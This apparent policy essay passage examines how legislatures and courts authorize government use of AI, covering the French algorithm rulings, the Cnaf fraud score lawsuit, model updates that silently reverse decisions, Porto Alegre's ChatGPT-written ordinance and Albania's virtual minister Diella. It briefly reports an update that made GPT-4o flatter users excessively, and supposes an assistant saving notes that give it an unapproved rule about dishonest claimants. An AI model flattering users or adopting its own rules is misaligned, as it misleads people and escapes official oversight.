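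It also makes legislators' work harder, because they have to understand the software well enough to limit it. Their limits may soon be out of date, although the authorities can revise the details. The Court did not decide whether existing safeguards are adequate for systems that learn, because the people who brought the case had not argued the point sufficiently.

### Software that arrives without a vote

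The nondelegation doctrine limits what power Congress may delegate, but most government use of AI begins inside agencies. When an official starts using an AI system under an existing law, Congress grants no new power, so there is no new delegation to challenge. Coglianese and Lehr expected this to be the more common situation because Congress did not write its statutes with algorithms in mind.

Courts then have to decide whether a law that gives a power to "the Secretary" lets the Secretary rely on a machine. Coglianese and Lehr thought it usually would, just as it lets the Secretary rely on assistants, provided the Secretary can overrule either. They also expected judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, as the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision then required. The Court abandoned that rule in *Loper Bright* (2024), so judges now interpret such statutes for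 themselves. Agencies can still argue that a machine is like an assistant, but they can no longer count on winning close cases.

Ordinary statutes have so far restrained agencies' use of software more than the nondelegation doctrine has. For example, DOGE had no statutory power over the humanities grants, and Arkansas had broken its own law on public notice.

Hesse's police also had their software before the state parliament voted on it. But German law requires a statutory basis for any interference with fundamental rights, no matter who starts it, so the parliament had to take responsibility for what the police were doing. The American nondelegation doctrine would not require Congress to vote on software an agency had already bought.

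Congress could create such a requirement itself. As Coglianese and Lehr point out, it may forbid one agency, or all of them, to hand decisions to machine learning. Less drastically, it could require a specific law before software makes final decisions about people's benefits, licenses or liberty. Members would then have to vote on each use, and voters could find out how each member voted.

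## Approving a system that later changes: the French rule

A legislature that votes on software can only vote on the version that exists that day. A year later the supplier may have replaced the model, or an official may have rewritten its instructions, but the approval still stands. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, dealt with part of this problem in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018). Under the ruling, officials may leave a decision about an individual entirely to an algorithm, but not to one that can revise its own rules without their control and validation.

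### The senators' objection

Until 2018, French data protection law banned decisions with legal effects that were based solely on software profiling a person. The Ministry of Higher Education broke this ban with the system it used to fill university places. For oversubscribed courses without selective entry, the software sorted applicants by school district, order of preference and family situation, and broke ties by lottery. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), the official commentary on a later ruling, the software then sent out offers that the universities had no control over. In August 2017, the data protection authority ordered the ministry to fix the system.

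The following year, a bill adapting French law to new EU rules relaxed the ban by letting public bodies base decisions about individuals on an algorithm alone, under certain conditions. A group of senators referred the bill to the Conseil constitutionnel (the Constitutional Council), which can review a law before it takes effect.

The senators argued that officials who relied on an algorithm would give up their own judgment of each person's situation. They were especially worried about algorithms that learn, because if a system could revise its own rules, officials would not know which rule had produced a decision, and nobody could publish the rules in advance. The French Constitution gives the power to make regulations mainly to the Prime Minister, so the senators thought the state would be abandoning that power to software.

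### Control and validation

The Conseil constitutionnel replied that the bill gave away no power to make rules. An algorithm could only apply rules and criteria that the "controller", the body responsible for the system, had defined in advance, and it had to apply existing law. The Council also relied on several safeguards:

- The decision must disclose that it rests on an algorithm, and officials must explain the algorithm's main features to anyone affected who asks. If they cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, they may not use the algorithm alone.
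- People must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not rely solely on the algorithm when it answers them. A judge who hears a later challenge can demand details of how the algorithm works.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or political opinions.
- The controller must keep control of the algorithm and of any changes to it, so that it can explain to each person, in detail and in terms they can understand, how the algorithm handled their case.

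The Council based its rule about learning systems on the agency's duty to explain its decisions, because an agency cannot explain a decision if the system has rewritten the rule behind it without anyone checking. The Council upheld the provision subject to that limit.

Under the safeguard about secrets, an agency cannot let a model decide alone if the law protects the model's workings from disclosure. French law protects information about the detection of offenses, so the safeguard would apply to an agency that kept a fraud model's workings secret for that reason, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions partly does.

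The official commentary of 2020 describes the rule as excluding self-learning algorithms, but the sentence it quotes excludes only those that change their rules without control and validation. The narrower reading fits the text better, and under it an agency could retrain a model every month as long as someone checked and approved each version before it was used. Finland is stricter and excludes all learning systems from fully automated decisions.

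The Council did not define "control and validation", which could mean anything from a signature to a test on thousands of old cases. The duty to explain partly clarifies what the phrase requires, because an official has to know which version was used to decide a case and how it works. Even a model that never changes could therefore break the French rule if nobody can explain it.

The larger weakness is that the controller approves its own changes to the algorithm and doesn't have to tell Parliament or any outside body about them. The provision, now article 47 of the French data protection law, still allows this.

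### Adding a human to the decision

The rule also applies only when the algorithm is the sole basis for a decision. In 2018 France replaced its university admissions system with Parcoursup, a platform that sends applications to each university, where a committee ranks the applicants for oversubscribed courses, often with software. About half of all programs used the ministry's spreadsheet tool in 2019.

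The student union UNEF asked two universities for their algorithms and source code. Both refused, because Parliament had limited this information to applicants who asked about their own cases after a decision. In April 2020 the Conseil constitutionnel recognized a constitutional right of access to administrative documents. It based this right on the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which gives the public the right to hold officials to account. But it let Parliament protect the secrecy of the committees' discussions, partly because no university could base its decision on an algorithm alone. The committee and then the head of the university had to assess each application.

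The ban on uncontrolled self-revision therefore did not apply. Instead, the Council required each university to publish its criteria after the admissions round and to disclose how far it had used algorithms. Outsiders can find out that a university has dropped a criterion or started using software, but only after that year's applicants have received their answers.

It is hard to tell how much the committees' judgment adds. Parcoursup's ethics committee described the local tools as mere spreadsheets that put files in order for discussion. France's national audit office thought the committees' work was increasingly automatic, and wanted the algorithms used for the first sorting to be published.

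The Conseil constitutionnel's *Dossier documentaire* (2023), the case file for a law on the Paris Olympics, also lists the 2018 decision among its precedents. That law allowed a trial of software that flags certain events on security-camera images. The bill in the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du jeudi 23 mars 2023* (2023) kept the software under permanent human control and did not allow its alerts alone to justify a decision about anyone. The Council upheld the trial on condition that the prefect, the state's local representative, end an authorization as soon as the reasons for granting it no longer hold. This protects against later changes more strongly than the 2018 rule, because the approval depends on conditions that must remain true.

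### A new model in the middle of a lawsuit

A current case in France shows how updating a system can affect people who are trying to challenge it. The country's family benefits fund, Cnaf, uses a risk score to help inspectors choose which households to check, according to its note on the latest model (Cnaf, 2026). In 2021, high scores led to 254,158 checks, affecting about 1.9% of the 13.66 million households receiving benefits.

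Fifteen organizations asked Cnaf to stop using the algorithm. Its director did not answer, which French law treats as a refusal, and in October 2024 the organizations took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In January 2026, with the case still pending, Cnaf began using a new model. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the case, welcomed the publication of the new model's source code. Cnaf had previously refused to publish the code of the algorithm then in use.

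But the lawsuit was about the earlier 2018 model. According to La Quadrature du Net's February brief, *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the claimants had asked for the old code and had not received it. The new code lists a coefficient for each factor, so anyone can see which characteristics raise a household's score. With the old coefficients as well, the claimants could have shown exactly what had changed.

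Cnaf had a good reason to update the model. The agency had begun filling in people's income declarations with data from employers and other organizations, and it reports that a year later people were approving 96% of these without asking for changes. A model trained on the mistakes people made when filling in the forms themselves would have become less useful. The new model calculates separate scores for the months before and after a household moved to prefilled declarations, then combines them.

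The claimants learned about both versions from an internal study given to Cnaf's ethics committee, on which some of them sit. The study compared the 5% of households with the highest scores to all recipients. The claimants read it as showing that groups such as families receiving an allowance for a disabled child were overrepresented in that top 5% under both versions. Cnaf disputes that the study is reliable enough to prove discrimination. If the claimants are right, Cnaf replaced the whole formula without removing the pattern they had complained about.

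A French judge first considers whether a regulation was lawful when the authority adopted it. If it was, the judge can still repeal it if new facts have made it unlawful by the day of the judgment. The claimants added an argument of this kind about the new model. They could do so because they already had a case in court and knew about the update, whereas a family with a single complaint would probably have neither advantage.

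The court also has to decide whether the score is a decision. La Quadrature du Net relies on a 2023 ruling in which the EU's highest court treated a credit score as an automated decision. Cnaf answers that its score is not a decision. But inspectors receive the files in order of their scores, and they check nearly all of the top 1%, according to minutes of the ethics committee. For those households, the score nearly determines whether they are inspected, though not what the inspector concludes.

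### Four kinds of change

The senators were thinking of software that rewrites itself. In most government systems today, a person or company changes the software, often without asking whoever approved the system.

| Change | Who decides | Would the approving body notice? |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor's new version | The vendor, unless the contract lets the department refuse or wait | Only if the vendor announces it or staff keep testing the system |
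| Retraining on new data | The department's technical staff or a contractor | Perhaps, since retraining usually leaves a record, but it can pass for routine maintenance |
| Learning during use | Nobody decides each change; someone decided earlier to allow them | Not without constant testing, because the system changes a little at a time |
| A changed prompt, tool or policy document | Any official or contractor who can edit it | Rarely, because the model and its version number stay the same |

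A vendor's new version is the hardest change for a department to control. Many departments use a language model on the vendor's servers and have no copy of their own. The vendor may be improving the model for millions of other customers and may never have tested it on benefit claims. It may also retire the old version, which forces the department to switch.

Retraining is easier to control, because the department chooses when to do it and can compare the results. But past decisions shape the new data. If a fraud model sends mostly young applicants to inspectors, inspectors will find most of their frauds among young applicants, and the next version may flag them even more often.

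The Conseil constitutionnel restricted learning during use, which can happen without any change to the model's internal numbers. Suppose an AI assistant saves notes on finished cases and consults them later. If it writes "claimants who send photos of documents are often dishonest", it has given itself a new rule. Under the French decision, an official should have to approve that note before the system acts on it.

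Minor-looking changes to a prompt or policy document can have the largest effects. If an official added the sentence "Treat unexplained deposits as income" to a benefit system's instructions, the system could start refusing people whose relatives had lent them money for rent. A change to a tool can have a similar effect, for example if a new search function finds only the first page of a bank statement.

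In three of these four changes, the system does not revise itself, so the French ban on uncontrolled self-revision does not fit them. The controller's broader duty to keep control of the algorithm and changes to it covers them better. A department that accepts a vendor's update without testing it has not kept control in any useful sense, even if it could have refused the update.

Updates to language models can change their behavior a great deal. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that customers were using under the same name. The March 2023 version correctly identified whether a number was prime or composite 84% of the time, and the June version 51% of the time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to a later model, GPT-4o, within days because it had made the model flatter users excessively.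 The company later said its usual tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

### A thousand reversed decisions

A system's overall accuracy can stay the same after a change that matters to many people. Suppose a system decides 100,000 benefit claims a year and is right 90% of the time. If an update reverses 1% of its decisions but leaves its accuracy at 90%, 1,000 people get a different answer than they would have before.

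If each claim has one right answer, every reversal either corrects a mistake or creates one. If 1,000 decisions are reversed and overall accuracy stays the same, the change must have corrected 500 mistakes and created 500 new ones, so 500 people who would have received the right answer now lose out.

The department has the best chance of noticing if all the reversals go in the same direction. If all 1,000 turn approvals into refusals, the refusal rate rises from 10% to 11%. To detect this by comparing claims decided before and after the update, the department needs about

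(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89) / 0.01² ≈ 14,750

decisions under each version. The number 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The system would take almost eight weeks to make 14,750 decisions with the new version. By then it would have refused about 150 more people than the old version.

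An update may change who is refused without changing the overall refusal rate. Suppose that each year the new version wrongly refuses 500 honest people with irregular wages whom the old version would have approved, and approves 500 with steady wages whom the old version would have wrongly refused. Total refusals and accuracy both stay the same, so no amount of data on either would reveal the change. If only 5,000 claimants a year have irregular wages, and the old version refused 10% of them, their refusal rate doubles to 20%. The department could detect that with about 200 of their claims under each version, or about two weeks' worth, if it checked this group separately.

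A better method is to run both versions on the same old claims before switching. With 300 randomly chosen claims, there is a 95% chance that at least one comes out differently. With all 100,000 of last year's claims, staff would have a list of roughly 1,000 reversals and could look for what those people have in common. (Language models sometimes answer the same question differently even without an update, so staff should also run the old version twice to see how often it disagrees with itself.)

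This test requires a working copy of the old version, which the department would have to secure in its contract with the vendor. The department would also need permission to keep the old claims, which contain people's private data.

### How to keep an approval valid

The simplest solution is to approve one version and forbid changes. The approval then still covers the system in use, and a claimant who appeals a year later can test the system that made the decision. But a fixed model can become less accurate as circumstances change, as Cnaf's probably would have once income declarations came pre-filled. A department also needs to fix security flaws without waiting for a committee to meet.

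Another solution is to approve certain changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit legal power to do this for medical devices since December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but other significant changes still need one.

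A benefits department could write a similar plan. It could, for example, allow staff to retrain the model every month on the same types of data, provided that each new version reverses no more than 0.2% of old decisions and does not raise any listed group's refusal rate by more than half a percentage point. Staff should count reversals against the version that the approving body saw. If they compared each version only with the previous one, twelve permitted updates could reverse up to 2.4% of decisions in a year.

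Plans of this kind work best when people agree on what counts as an improvement. A device that detects tumors, for example, should find more of them with fewer false alarms. But a change to a fraud model might catch more fraud while delaying more honest claimants, and engineers should not be able to approve that trade-off just because it falls within a technical limit. The legislature, or a body it has named, would have to set the limits with such trade-offs in mind.

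The EU's AI Act requires advance approval for high-risk systems and a new assessment after any "substantial modification". High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider set out in the original assessment do not count. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to benefit systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

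The change that reversed a thousand decisions might not count as substantial under this definition. The system's purpose has not changed, and a provider that judges compliance by overall accuracy would see no problem. The provider of a benefit system also carries out the assessment, so the company that made the change decides whether it was substantial. The definition is useful for a change of purpose, such as when a model that ranked claims for review is used to refuse them. It is less reliable when an update helps some claimants at the expense of others.

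Re-approval triggers should therefore be things that an outsider can check. If the contract requires the vendor to announce updates and the department logs its edits, an outsider can easily identify a new version from the vendor, a new type of data, or an edit to the instructions that changes who qualifies. The number of reversed decisions is also easy to check once staff have run the comparison. A named official, rather than the legislature, could approve most updates and publish the results, and elected politicians could decide on those that move benefits from one group to another.

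Triggers work only if someone notices them. With an expiry date, the approval lapses even if every change to the system seemed too small to report. An expiry date also puts the burden on those who want to keep the system rather than on claimants who want to stop it. But a department that has dismissed its caseworkers cannot let an approval lapse without stopping payments, so legislators would have little choice but to renew it. An expiry date therefore needs a workable fallback, such as returning to the last approved version or keeping enough staff to handle urgent claims.

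For a system that decides benefit claims, I would be wrong to suggest that one method is enough.

Freezing the system's version between reviews keeps appeals meaningful, while limits on changes, set in advance, let staff make routine repairs. Having the approval expire after perhaps two years catches gradual changes that the other two measures miss. A small council with a bus-card program could manage with far fewer safeguards.

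### Officials and statutes change too

Human government also changes without a new vote, as caseworkers retire, new managers bring new priorities, and courts change what a statute means. Sweden's school transport law, for example, did not need a new vote after the courts settled what counts as a student's home. If approval remains valid after changes like these, it is fair to ask why a software update should cancel it.

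This is a good argument against requiring a new vote for every update. Legislators write laws in general terms partly so that others can adapt them, and a benefits system that could never change would harm people in new ways.

The usual reply, that software changes faster and affects more people, is true when software is compared with individual officials but not with the orders they receive. An update can change every decision in the country overnight, while a new caseworker changes only the decisions in one caseload, and colleagues who disagree continue as before. But a department can also change thousands of decisions the next morning by sending a memo to all its caseworkers, and Robodebt reached hundreds of thousands of people without any AI.

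The difference in visibility matters more. A court hears both sides and publishes its reasons. Even a secret memo has to reach the people who apply it, and any of them may object, tell a union or talk to a journalist. When a vendor updates a model, everyone in the department may be unaware that the rule has changed, and the vendor may not know how the update affects benefit claims, so the official responsible for the decisions may have no chance to correct it.

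A department can have an old model decide today's claims again and compare the answers, which it could not do with the caseworkers of five years ago. To do this, it must have kept a copy of the model and a record of the instructions, tools and documents that went with it.

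## A city law written by ChatGPT: Porto Alegre

When an AI system only drafts a law, elected politicians can read every word before they vote. The law then stays the same until the legislature amends it, even if the AI system is updated. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that began as ChatGPT's answer to a one-sentence prompt. The councilor who introduced it had kept this secret from the others.

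### One sentence, eight articles

Ramiro Rosário, a councilor, wanted to stop the city's water department, DMAE, from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He asked the department for help with a bill and got no reply, according to a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished. In June 2023 he asked ChatGPT for a municipal law that would prohibit the department from charging a property owner for a new meter after a theft. His only other instruction was that the bill should come from the legislature and not the executive, according to Scottish Legal News' *Brazil*, which gives the request in English.

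ChatGPT took about 15 seconds to produce eight articles and a justification. Rosário's office copied them word for word into the electronic files of the city council, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre. A council document shows this draft alongside the version that went forward.

| Matter | Rosário's request | ChatGPT's draft | The law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Property owner | Property owner | User of the water service |
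| Reporting a theft | Not mentioned | Owner must report it immediately | User must report it immediately |
| Deadline for a new meter | Not mentioned | 30 days | 30 days |
| If the department is late | Not mentioned | No water bills for the time without a meter | No charge for the time without a reading |
| Careless residents | Not mentioned | Department may charge for the meter | Department may charge for the meter |
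| Further rules | Not mentioned | Department may write them | Deleted |

Rosário did not come up with the 30-day deadline. "Who knows where she got the 30-day thing from!" he told the Journal. He also liked the idea of waiving late bills and kept it "even though it wasn't mine", according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024).

The council's file shows that its drafting staff revised ChatGPT's text before the council received it, although the Journal and the Associated Press both reported that it arrived exactly as ChatGPT had written it. The staff noticed that the justification broke off, so Rosário's office had ChatGPT write a shorter one. The staff then fitted the articles into a 1987 water law. Some of their changes had legal effects, although they described the work as correcting spelling and improving legislative technique. Replacing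 "owner" with "user" extended the protection to tenants who pay their own water bills, and deleting article 7 removed the department's express power to write further rules. Most of what ChatGPT had added still became law.

In July the council's attorney found the bill lawful (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, *Parecer Prévio nº 713/23*, 2023). The attorney noted that users are normally responsible for a stolen meter because they have a duty to look after it, but that a law could transfer this responsibility to the city. ChatGPT's justification, which Rosário submitted under his own name (*Projeto de Lei Complementar*, 2023), treated the meter's security as already the department's responsibility. It therefore presented a change in who pays as the enforcement of an existing duty. The drafting staff had left the justification alone, and the attorney did not point out the discrepancy. In August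 the constitution and justice committee voted seven to none, with Rosário among the seven, that the bill faced no legal obstacle (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, *Parecer CCJ*, 2023).

The mayor signed the bill on November 23 as Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023). Six days later, Rosário revealed on social media that ChatGPT had written it. Jeantet and Savarese (2023), in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, quote him as saying that if he had revealed this earlier, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". He thought it would be unfair to residents to risk losing the law for that reason, and he also wanted to start a debate about AI.

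Hamilton Sossmeier, the council's president, called the law a "dangerous precedent" and worried that more complex ones would follow. He soon changed his mind after reading more about the subject and concluding that AI drafting would be a trend. Another councilor, João Bosco Vaz, wanted the law revoked and said Rosário should have talked to the other councilors first. Rosário said colleagues felt duped and accused him of lying to them.

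### What the council authorized

The councilors authorized a new article of fewer than 150 words. They gave ChatGPT no power, since it could not introduce the bill, vote on it or change it afterward. Rosário could introduce the bill because any councilor may propose laws on such matters, and the other councilors could have amended or rejected it.

Waldron, who defends majority rule as a way of giving each person's view equal weight, argues in other chapters of *Law and Disagreement* that a statute's authority belongs to its text. The many members of a modern legislature have different backgrounds and aims and cannot rely on shared understandings, so they need a fixed text to debate, amend and vote on. One councilor might support the meter law out of sympathy for victims of theft, another to punish a slow department, and a third in return for help with another bill. After amendments, the law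 may match nobody's original plan. The majority agreed only to the words, so a judge who followed the sponsor's intentions instead would give one member's wishes a force that the others never voted for.

On this view, it makes no difference whether ChatGPT had any intentions, because Rosário's intentions would not have settled the law's meaning even if he had written every clause.

But legislators who vote for a text they do not understand have decided little. Waldron values large assemblies partly because their members bring different experience to a proposal, and they cannot do that with a bill they have not read. Still, if a law bound people only when every legislator understood every clause, few long statutes would be binding. A more reasonable requirement is that members have a real chance to read the text, and that someone who answers to them can explain what each important provision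 does and why it is there.

Porto Alegre's law easily met the first part of this requirement, because anyone could read it in about a minute. It met the second part less well, because Rosário could say what the 30-day rule did but not why it was 30 days.

If the water department misses the 30-day deadline for replacing a stolen meter, the rule appears to cancel the charges for the whole period without a reading, not just for the days after the deadline. Suppose a household normally pays 3 reais a day for water. If the department replaces the meter on day 30, it can still charge 90 reais for that period, but if it takes one more day, it can charge nothing. A harsh penalty may be a good way to hurry a slow department, but the council could have waived only the charges for the days after the deadline. Anyone drafting the rule by hand would probably have had to think about which to choose.

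The exception for careless residents could matter more. Rosário asked for a ban on charging people, and ChatGPT added a case in which the department may charge them. The department must prove that the resident failed to take "adequate" security measures, which the law does not define. If a court accepted that a meter in an open front yard needs a locked cage, the exception could cover many of the people Rosário wanted to help.

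The secrecy may have led councilors to read the bill less carefully, though it did not change the text they voted on. According to the Journal, Rosário's six-person team would normally have spent several days on such a bill, including checking whether it was constitutional. Colleagues who assumed the team had done this work had less reason to do it themselves. That is a good reason to be angry with Rosário, but the law is still the council's own, and councilors who regret their votes can try to repeal it.

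### Laws that someone else wrote

Politicians rarely write the laws they pass. In Britain, lawyers in the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel draft nearly all government bills. They work from departments' instructions, and a minister has to defend the result in Parliament. If a member asks why a deadline is 30 days, an official can usually find out.

Interest groups also write laws. The New York Times reported in 2013 that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a US House bill to loosen financial regulation. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared bills in American state legislatures with model bills, which are ready-made texts that companies and campaigners circulate. They found that legislators had copied at least 10,000 bills almost entirely from such models over eight years, and that more than 2,100 of these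 became law. One model, the Asbestos Transparency Act, made it harder for people harmed by asbestos to win compensation, although it sounded as if it would help them.

If a vote can authorize a bill written by a bank, it can authorize one written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT is in one way a safer author, since it had no money at stake in the price of water meters. But legislators who know that a bank wrote a bill also know which clauses to be suspicious of. An AI draft may be biased by its training data, its developer's choices or the prompt, and its readers have no obvious place to start looking for the bias.

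Rosário defended the law by saying that councilors commonly copy laws from other cities, and that ChatGPT does much the same by drawing on laws already on the internet. This is only partly true. A councilor who copies another city's meter law can call that city and ask what it cost. ChatGPT gave no source for its 30-day rule, so there was no city to call. And if a hundred councils ask the same model for a bill, many may end up with the same deadline. It would look as if each had separately judged 30 days to be about right, when perhaps no one had.

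### Drafting where no legislature has to agree

In the United Arab Emirates, federal laws do not need an elected legislature's consent. The Federal National Council debates bills, but the country's rulers appoint half of its 40 members and can enact laws over its objections.

The Emirati cabinet approved an AI system for lawmaking in April 2025. It is meant to help research, draft, evaluate and enact laws, and to speed up the process by as much as 70%, according to the Dubai Media Office. Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) describes plans for a database that combines laws with court judgments and data on government services, so that the system can track the effects of laws and suggest changes. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office in the cabinet's secretariat leads the work. The UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its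 New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) announced a May session about the office for more than 120 officials.

A government white paper puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law" and promises human oversight and transparency, Pinsent Masons reports. Those priorities are sensible, and many democracies would benefit from checking more often whether their laws work. But in the Emirates, the people overseeing the system answer to the rulers. AI takes away little democratic authorization there because there was little to begin with. It may, however, reduce the need for officials to work through each draft, which would give them fewer chances to object.

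Congress has delegated rulemaking powers to American agencies, so it does not usually vote on each rule. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation, which regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals, planned to draft its rules with a version of Google's Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues "We want good enough," according to meeting notes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

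More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before. The presenter told them that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing and that staff could do the rest, including catching its errors. When he gave Gemini a topic, it produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text that would become law. Some employees called the plan irresponsible. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished at the time of the report.

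One employee recalled that the presenter also described most of a rule's preamble as "word salad". But agencies use the preamble to explain their evidence and answer objections, and American courts can strike down a rule if the explanation is inadequate. If officials decide what they want and then have Gemini write the explanation, the published reasons may not be the reasons anyone acted on, which is a serious loss when no legislature votes on the rule.

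As in Arkansas, the public still normally gets a chance to comment on a proposed rule, and the department must respond to the main criticisms. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law, thinks it makes sense to try such tools as long as agencies are skeptical of them. But agencies also use AI to sort public comments, and an official at the department's transit agency predicted that people will eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". A human might then never read someone's objection to a rule that Gemini drafted.

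The Department of Government Efficiency, which used ChatGPT to pick humanities grants to cancel, also planned to use AI to remove federal regulations. In July 2025 The Washington Post described a leaked presentation on a tool that would examine about 200,000 regulations, help eliminate half of them, and draft the documents for lawyers to edit. According to the presentation, the housing department had already used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. An employee there told the Post that the tool had misread the law several times. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

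### How a drafter gains control

Whoever drafts a law can decide which options the voters see. Rosário assumed in his request that the water department should pay for stolen meters, and ChatGPT wrote a bill on that assumption. The city might instead have installed meters in locked boxes, or bought plastic ones that thieves could not sell for scrap. A council given one bill can only pass it, reject it or amend it. A tool that lists regulations for repeal has a similar influence, because officials will look hardest at the regulations on the list and may never examine the others.

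Volume also shifts power to the drafter. If each draft rule took 20 minutes, one employee could produce 24 in an eight-hour day. If each ran to 50 pages and a careful reader needed three minutes a page, reading them all would take 60 hours, so it would take seven or eight colleagues to keep up with one employee using a chatbot. The rules are already too long for anyone to master. McLaughlin and Scacchi's *Navigating the Web of Agency Authority with AI* reports that the US Code of Federal Regulations has more than 190,000 pages, which would take the same reader almost five years of full-time work.

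McLaughlin and Scacchi see this as a reason to use AI. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian legal group, has used Gemini to link each part of the Code to the statutes behind it and judge how closely they match. Anyone can search the results, including people who couldn't afford a lawyer for this work. The foundation measured the model's accuracy at 94%. If that rate held across the more than 56,000 delegations in the database, about 3,400 entries would be wrong. That error rate is acceptable in a research tool whose users check the original statute, but not in a list of rules to repeal.

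The drafter's control may be hardest to notice when the law is interpreted. Suppose Porto Alegre's water department asked ChatGPT whether a resident had taken "adequate" security measures. The model that introduced the exception would then decide whom it covered, and the answer could change with the next update. Waldron's argument relies on a statute's words being public and on many people being able to argue about what they mean. If officials, lawyers and residents all ask the same model, they may still share the text but no longer interpret it independently. The Emirati plan carries a similar risk, because a system that helps write a law would also help evaluate it.

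### What safeguards would cost

Barry Finegold, a state senator in Massachusetts, used ChatGPT in early 2023 to help write a bill regulating AI, and disclosed that he had. Finegold estimates that ChatGPT did 70% of the work and wants a watermark on any text it generates. Such labels are easy to add, but legislators will soon learn very little from them if they appear on nearly every bill.

Sponsors could more usefully list the provisions they had not asked for. Rosário would have listed five: the duty to report a theft, the deadline, the waived bills, the exception for careless residents and the department's power to write further rules. The list might also have eased his worry about prejudice by giving his colleagues something to discuss besides ChatGPT. Some might still have rejected the bill because ChatGPT wrote it, but legislators are allowed to vote for bad reasons, and a sponsor who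 hides a fact to prevent this is making part of their decision for them.

Anyone can now check such a list for the meter law, because the council's file contains the prompt, ChatGPT's draft and the staff's revisions. Keeping these records for every bill would take little space. But if legislatures published every exchange with a chatbot, staff might stop asking naive questions or exploring unpopular ideas. Legislatures could limit the record to the instructions and drafts behind the text that a sponsor introduces.

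Requiring time to read has a bigger drawback, since it delays urgent laws along with careless ones. The US House of Representatives has a rule that members should have 72 hours with a bill before they vote, but it can waive the rule. Extra days also help little if the number of bills grows just as fast. An AI summary could help, preferably from a different model than the one that drafted the bill, but summaries leave things out. Porto Alegre's law could fairly be summarized as "bans charges for stolen water meters," but a councilor who read only that would miss the exception.

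Independent review would catch more. The council's attorney and the constitution committee considered only whether the bill was lawful, and the attorney's opinion said its merits were for the councilors to judge. A reviewer with a wider task could have asked the water department how many meters thieves take each year and how long it takes to replace one. That might take an afternoon for a law this short, but a rule on aircraft safety could take engineers and lawyers weeks, using up much of the time that Gemini saves. The Department of Transportation would also have to find these people, and by January 2026 it had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 attorneys.

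## Albania's AI minister

Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, gave an AI system a public title with no legal power, whereas Ramiro Rosário hid ChatGPT's part in a law that took full legal effect. On September 11, 2025, Rama presented a new cabinet to the governing Socialist Party. The cabinet included Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online services portal, e-Albania, as a minister. According to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025), Diella would oversee all public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services from private companies. The official documents issued over the next eight days made Rama responsible for Diella but did not appoint it as a minister.

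### Two decrees and a vote

Under Albania's constitution, the majority party proposes a prime minister, whom the president appoints. The prime minister then proposes ministers, whom the president also appoints. Parliament must approve the government's program and membership, and the ministers swear an oath before taking office.

President Bajram Begaj signed the first decree on September 12. It appointed only Rama, whose party had won its fourth term in May, but also made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running Diella. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) places this clause in a later decree on the rest of the cabinet. But Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* includes a statement in which the president's office identified the clause as Article 2 of the decree appointing Rama and added that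 it followed the Socialist Party's proposal.

The English and Albanian texts also differ on what Rama was to set up. The Albanian Government's English list of the cabinet says "virtual Ministry", while the Albanian list in the magazine Argumentum (2025) says *ministrit virtual*, a virtual minister. In both versions, the clause gives a job only to Rama, not to Diella. When journalists asked whether the arrangement violated the constitution, Begaj stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025).

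Begaj appointed the other ministers in a separate decree. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* lists 16 people, and Diella is not among them.

Parliament met on September 18. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that Rama had a three-minute video of Diella played on two large screens and that opposition members banged on their tables. The session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote, and the government's program passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

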